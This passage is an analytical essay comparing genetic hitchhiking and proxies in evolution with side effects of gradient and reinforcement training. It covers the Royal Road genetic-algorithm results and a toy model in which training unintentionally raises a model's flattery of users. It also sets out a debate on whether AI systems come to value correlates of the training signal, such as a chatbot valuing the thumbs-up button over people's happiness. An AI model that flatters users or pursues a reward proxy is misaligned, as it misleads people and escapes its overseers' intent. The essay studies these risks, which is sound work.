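Computer scientists have seen hitchhiking in genetic algorithms, which are simple enough to check what causes it. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s. It copies the better ones more often, crosses pairs of them and flips a few bits at random. In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed the Royal Road functions, a set of problems they expected to suit this method.

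In the simplest one, a string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. Each block of all 1s adds 8 points, so the best string scores 64, and an incomplete block adds nothing. Crossing a string that has one complete block with a string that has another should quickly produce a string with both. The researchers expected simple hill climbing, which improves a single string by changing one bit at a time, to do badly because it has to get eight bits right before the score rises.

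Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared the methods by how many strings each one had to score before it found the best one, averaged over 200 runs:

| Method | Strings scored |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Never succeeded within 256,000 |

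Random-mutation hill climbing flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. The other two climbers keep a change only if the score rises, and restart from a new random string when no single flip raises it. Mitchell and Forrest point out in *Fitness Landscapes* that accepting equal scores made a big difference, because it lets the climber move among strings with the same score until it completes another block by chance.

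The genetic algorithm was about ten times slower than the best hill climber, and the researchers attributed this at least partly to hitchhiking. Once a string with a few complete blocks appeared, its copies spread quickly, along with whatever 0s it had elsewhere. Those 0s became common throughout the population, especially near the complete blocks, where crossing was least likely to separate them. Although the population was large, its strings were nearly all the same in those positions.

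Mitchell and colleagues also worked out how fast each method could be. A random-mutation climber needs about 301 evaluations to complete one block of eight. As more blocks are complete, more of its flips fall inside finished blocks and achieve nothing. With one of eight blocks finished, for instance, only seven in eight flips are useful. The expected total is

301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

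which is close to the measured 6,179. They compared this with an idealised genetic algorithm, which draws a new random string each time, recognises any complete block in it and copies just that block into a saved string. It would need about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations. Nothing can hitchhike in this version, because only the useful block is copied. It is about 88 times faster than the real genetic algorithm, though hitchhiking need not account for the whole difference. The idealised version also knows in advance which blocks count, which no real algorithm does.

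One version of the task reduced the hitchhiking by combining three changes. It put 24 useless bits between neighbouring blocks, so that an exchange could fall between two blocks without cutting either. It gave smaller rewards for progress, so that successful strings took over more slowly, and it used a larger population of 2,000. In preliminary runs, the population kept copies of every block throughout. Adding only the useless bits to the original task had made little difference, which suggests that the slower selection and the larger population mattered more.

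In another version, which had 128 bits, no spacers, and the same gentler rewards, the genetic algorithm beat the hill climber. It completed larger groups of blocks much sooner and reached the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth level within a million evaluations.

These results support step 1, with a qualification. The hill climber also scores whole strings, but it avoids hitchhiking because it has only one string, and the bits outside the finished blocks can keep changing without lowering its score. Hitchhiking occurs in the genetic algorithm because copying a successful string spreads the useless bits faster than mutation and crossing can vary them. The size of the effect therefore depends on how fast selection is relative to separation, as in the formula for a selective sweep.

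Gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of parameters and has no population of copies. In this respect it is closer to the hill climber.

### Selection as noisy gradient descent

A well-known proof shows that, under certain conditions, natural selection amounts to gradient descent with noise. This might seem to imply that hitchhiking must occur in both or in neither.

In the proof, a genome is a point with many continuous coordinates. A parent produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, which differs from it by a small random vector m. Selection then keeps one of the two, and the fitter one is more likely to survive. If g is the gradient of fitness, the mutant replaces the copy with a probability of about ½ + c(m · g), where c measures how sharp selection is. Mutations have no preferred direction, so the ½ contributes nothing to the average change. The average change in coordinate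 i per round is

c σ² gᵢ,

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each coordinate. On average, then, the genome moves in the direction of the gradient.

The proof assumes a fixed fitness function, a genome of fixed length with continuous values, mutations that are extremely small and equally likely in every direction, a single parent, and no recombination. A second version allows a large population with recombination, but assumes the population mixes completely and that mutations are too small to affect each other's chances of spreading. The author says that none of these simplifications is wholly true of natural selection.

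A coordinate that doesn't affect fitness has gᵢ = 0, so it doesn't move on average, consistent with step 3. But selection keeps or discards each mutant as a whole, so every successful mutation also changes all the useless coordinates at random. Suppose one coordinate affects fitness, with a gradient of 1, and let c = 1 and σ = 0.01. After 5,000 rounds, that coordinate has risen by about 0.5 on average. About half of the mutants have succeeded, so each useless coordinate has typically moved by 0.01 × √2,500 = 0.5, up or down.

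Making the mutations smaller leaves the total wandering of the useless coordinates unchanged, because the same progress then takes more rounds. The wandering shrinks only if selection becomes sharper. Gradient descent on the full training set makes the same progress without moving the useless coordinates.

The proof therefore concerns the average step, but hitchhiking consists of deviations from that average. Similarly, a selective sweep doesn't change a neutral allele's expected frequency, although in any one population the sweep makes the allele common or rare.

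The most detailed criticism of the proof also concerns noise. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the examples in each batch. Suppose two parameters have derivatives of 2z and 3z on an example, where z varies between examples and averages zero overall. The two derivatives for any batch are then 2 and 3 times the batch's average z, so training always moves the two parameters together. The proof's model instead makes their random changes independent. The author replied that a more realistic model of selection, with changing environments, would also produce correlated changes, and that geneticists often find them. He acknowledged that he had not shown the two kinds of noise to be equivalent.

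When two parameters always move together, each moves because of its own derivative on the batch, not because of the other. If one had no effect on any example's loss, it would stay still while the other moved. Linked alleles are different, because a neutral allele has no effect of its own and changes in frequency only because of its neighbour.

Batch noise also has a limit that genetic drift lacks. If a parameter affects the output but its best value is zero, every random step away from zero raises the average loss, and later gradients push it back toward zero, whereas nothing pushes a neutral allele back to its earlier frequency.

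### What a derivative establishes

Steps 2 and 3 hold up well. According to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, natural selection cannot isolate the effect of changing one trait while everything else stays the same. Backpropagation in effect does this for every parameter at each step. Recombination does something similar for alleles, but slowly, by placing each allele next to many different neighbours over the generations so that selection can act on its average effect.

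However, this result applies only to very small changes, so a derivative of zero doesn't prove that a parameter is useless. Suppose that a network's output is the product of two parameters u and v and an input, and that both parameters are zero. Changing either one alone has no effect, so both derivatives are zero, although raising both together might lower the loss. Similarly, testing the yeast mutations in *HSL7* and *KEL1* one at a time would show no benefit, because they help only in combination.

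A parameter's derivative also doesn't show what the parameter does. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares answers Pope and Belrose that having a network's weights is far from understanding what is going on inside it. Having the weights gives him some hope, but he thinks research into their meaning is too slow.

The derivative is also exact only for the training loss. If the grass behind a cow helps to classify the training pictures, gradient descent strengthens the weights that detect grass because they help to lower that loss, so the four steps don't exclude this.

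### Parameters and traits

Step 4 doesn't follow from the others, because step 3 is about parameters and step 4 is about anything in a network, including its behaviour. A behaviour usually depends on many parameters, each of which usually affects many behaviours.

Suppose a model has three parameters, a, b and c, which all start at zero. On the training prompts its output is a + b, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². On another kind of prompt, which never occurs in training, the model flatters the user with strength b + c. The loss's derivatives with respect to a and b are always equal, so gradient descent raises both to 0.5, where the loss is zero. The derivative with respect to c is always zero, so c doesn't move. The strength of the flattery still rises from 0 to 0.5, because b does.

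This flattery is a hitchhiker by the test of changing one trait alone, because setting c to −0.5 would remove it completely and leave the training loss at zero. But gradient descent never makes this change, because c does not affect the loss. That same fact was supposed to rule out hitchhiking, but here it keeps the flattery in place. A small amount of weight decay would not remove it either, since it would leave c at zero and shrink a and b only slightly.

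In general, if T measures some trait of a network, one small update changes it by about

ΔT ≈ −η ∇T · ∇L,

where ∇T · ∇L multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The trait stays the same if it and the loss depend on different parameters, or if the contributions cancel. Otherwise it changes, whether or not any training example involves it. In the example, b is the only parameter that the two share, and it accounts for the whole change.

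This resembles pleiotropy, since one change has two effects and nothing corresponds to the chromosome. OpenAI's goblins probably spread in this way to conversations without the Nerdy instruction. Unlike two effects of a single allele, the two behaviours can be separated, because c can cancel the flattery. But that requires training on prompts that bring out the flattery, with a loss that penalises it.

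The argument fails for reinforcement learning even when no parameters are shared. In the two-choice example, the verbal tic had its own parameter and the average push on it was zero, yet the tic still became more common along with the good method. The reward went to the completion as a whole, so in this respect reinforcement learning works like natural selection as described in step 1.

The argument does show the narrower point that, in supervised training with small steps, a parameter that affects no training example's loss does not move, however its neighbours change. A neutral allele, by contrast, can become more common because it is near a favoured one.

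### Correlates of the training signal

The most widely debated claim about unintended results of training does not depend on hitchhiking. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that AI systems will end up valuing various odd "correlates of the training signal" rather than what people train them to care about. He compares this to human tastes in food. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people want tasty food, not whatever food they think will help them leave descendants, and their tastes have complications such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted.

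A taste for sugar is a proxy in the terms of the earlier table, because sugary food helped our ancestors survive and so the taste itself contributed to their success. A proof that gradient training has no hitchhikers would not refute Soares's claim, because a proxy has a non-zero derivative and gradient descent strengthens it. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* raises the same problem against Pope and Belrose. Even with a safe target, training might find an AI that pursues something else that only correlated with the target during training.

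Marks gives the example of a chatbot whose human overseers reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button, which they press during training exactly when they are happy. The model might come to value people's happiness or the pressing of the button, and Marks doesn't think it is obvious which. He expects both to be about equally simple for a model that knows a lot about the world, so a preference for simple features would not determine which one it learns. Since the two always occur together in training, the loss is the same whichever one the model values. This is the same situation as in the regression example, where two features match in every case and gradient descent splits the weight between them. Marks adds that a model can only value the button once it knows that the button exists, so the problem might appear suddenly as models become more capable.

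Critics have mostly attacked Soares's comparison with evolution. One objected that evolution sets up a learning process rather than shaping minds directly, roughly as an engineer chooses the settings for a training run. On this view, people come to like ice cream because they eat it and it triggers a reward. They learned to like what their reward system rewarded, which makes misalignment look less likely. The critic also doubted that the evolutionary analogy had correctly predicted anything about gradient descent, and thought the brain was a better model.

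One answer made the same claim without relying on evolution. In it, a designer builds human beings to have many descendants and gives them sensible drives, such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them on the savanna, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. They invent ice cream and video games, and they take drugs to change the drives they dislike. The people in this story learn from rewards, as the critic wanted, but the designer still could not have foreseen what they would value, and the developers of an AI would be in the same position.

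This seems right but incomplete. The critic locates the proxy in the reward system instead of the learner, and developers have to write a reward too. However, the designer stops intervening once she lets people go, whereas developers can retrain a model after its release, at least while they still control it.

Another critic compares training to dog breeding, because breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward, and dogs have turned out mostly friendly. This comparison fits how developers train models better than evolution on the savanna does, and it reflects their greater control. But that control does not make side effects less likely. Tomato breeders chose which traits to select for, and they unintentionally changed the fruit's chemistry too.

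None of this is strong evidence about how often trained models acquire odd values. The participants mostly argued from analogies, and several said that studying trained networks directly would be more informative.

### Whether the effect is rarer

Someone who concedes that gradient training has some hitchhiking might still argue that it has less than genomes do, but the available percentages cannot settle this. A 2018 study found that more than 95% of the human genome is affected by background selection or biased gene conversion, and a survey of ImageNet classified 12.6% of 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the problem is about eight times as common in genomes.

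The two figures have different denominators. A genome has a definite number of letters, each with a place on a chromosome, so a share of the genome is well defined, but a network has no fixed number of features. The ImageNet survey looked at the five units that mattered most for each class. Looking at fifty, or splitting the same layer into 32,768 features with a sparse autoencoder, would give a different percentage for the same network. A share of tasks or benchmarks similarly depends on which ones researchers include, and they often pick those where they expect shortcuts.

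The numerators also differ. The genome figure counts places where selection on neighbouring DNA or biased repair has altered genetic variation, even slightly, and much of that change is a loss. The ImageNet figure counts features that a network uses but its designers would not want it to. These features are proxies if they lower the training loss. Neither figure counts useless variants or features that have become common.

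A fairer comparison would apply two training methods to the same problem, as the Royal Road experiments did. Researchers could plant a trait that has no effect on the loss in identical small networks, then train them by mutation and selection, with and without recombination, and by gradient descent. They would stop every run at the same loss, because a generation and a gradient step are not comparable units, and measure the share of runs in which the trait changed by more than some fixed amount. The four-step argument predicts no change under gradient descent if the trait has its own parameters. If the trait shares parameters with the task, the formula for ΔT predicts that it will usually change. The test has to include the shared case, since genes have several effects too.

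A second comparison could draw on the yeast experiments, in which nearly 80% of the mutations that had become reasonably common had no detectable effect on fitness. The equivalent for language models would be the share of traits changed during reinforcement learning that could be edited out without lowering the reward. Researchers would have to choose the traits at random before training. Soubki and colleagues' results can't provide this share because they picked ten of their 15 features for their correlation with reward. Even with a random list, the share would be somewhat arbitrary, because traits, unlike mutations, don't come as separate units.

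The strength of hitchhiking is easier to compare in particular cases. A neutral allele rises at a fraction of the favoured allele's rate. That fraction is the neutral allele's frequency on chromosomes that carry the favoured allele minus its frequency on those that do not. The same formula works for the verbal tic, where the fraction is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the tic rises by 15 percentage points while the good method rises by 50. In both cases, a fraction of 1 means the passenger spreads as fast as the trait it accompanies, and 0 means it does not spread.

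On a chromosome, recombination lowers this number over generations. In the tic example it stays at 0.3, because nothing in the reward changes how often the tic follows each method. Measuring it at several points while training real models would show whether their associations weaken faster or more slowly than under recombination.
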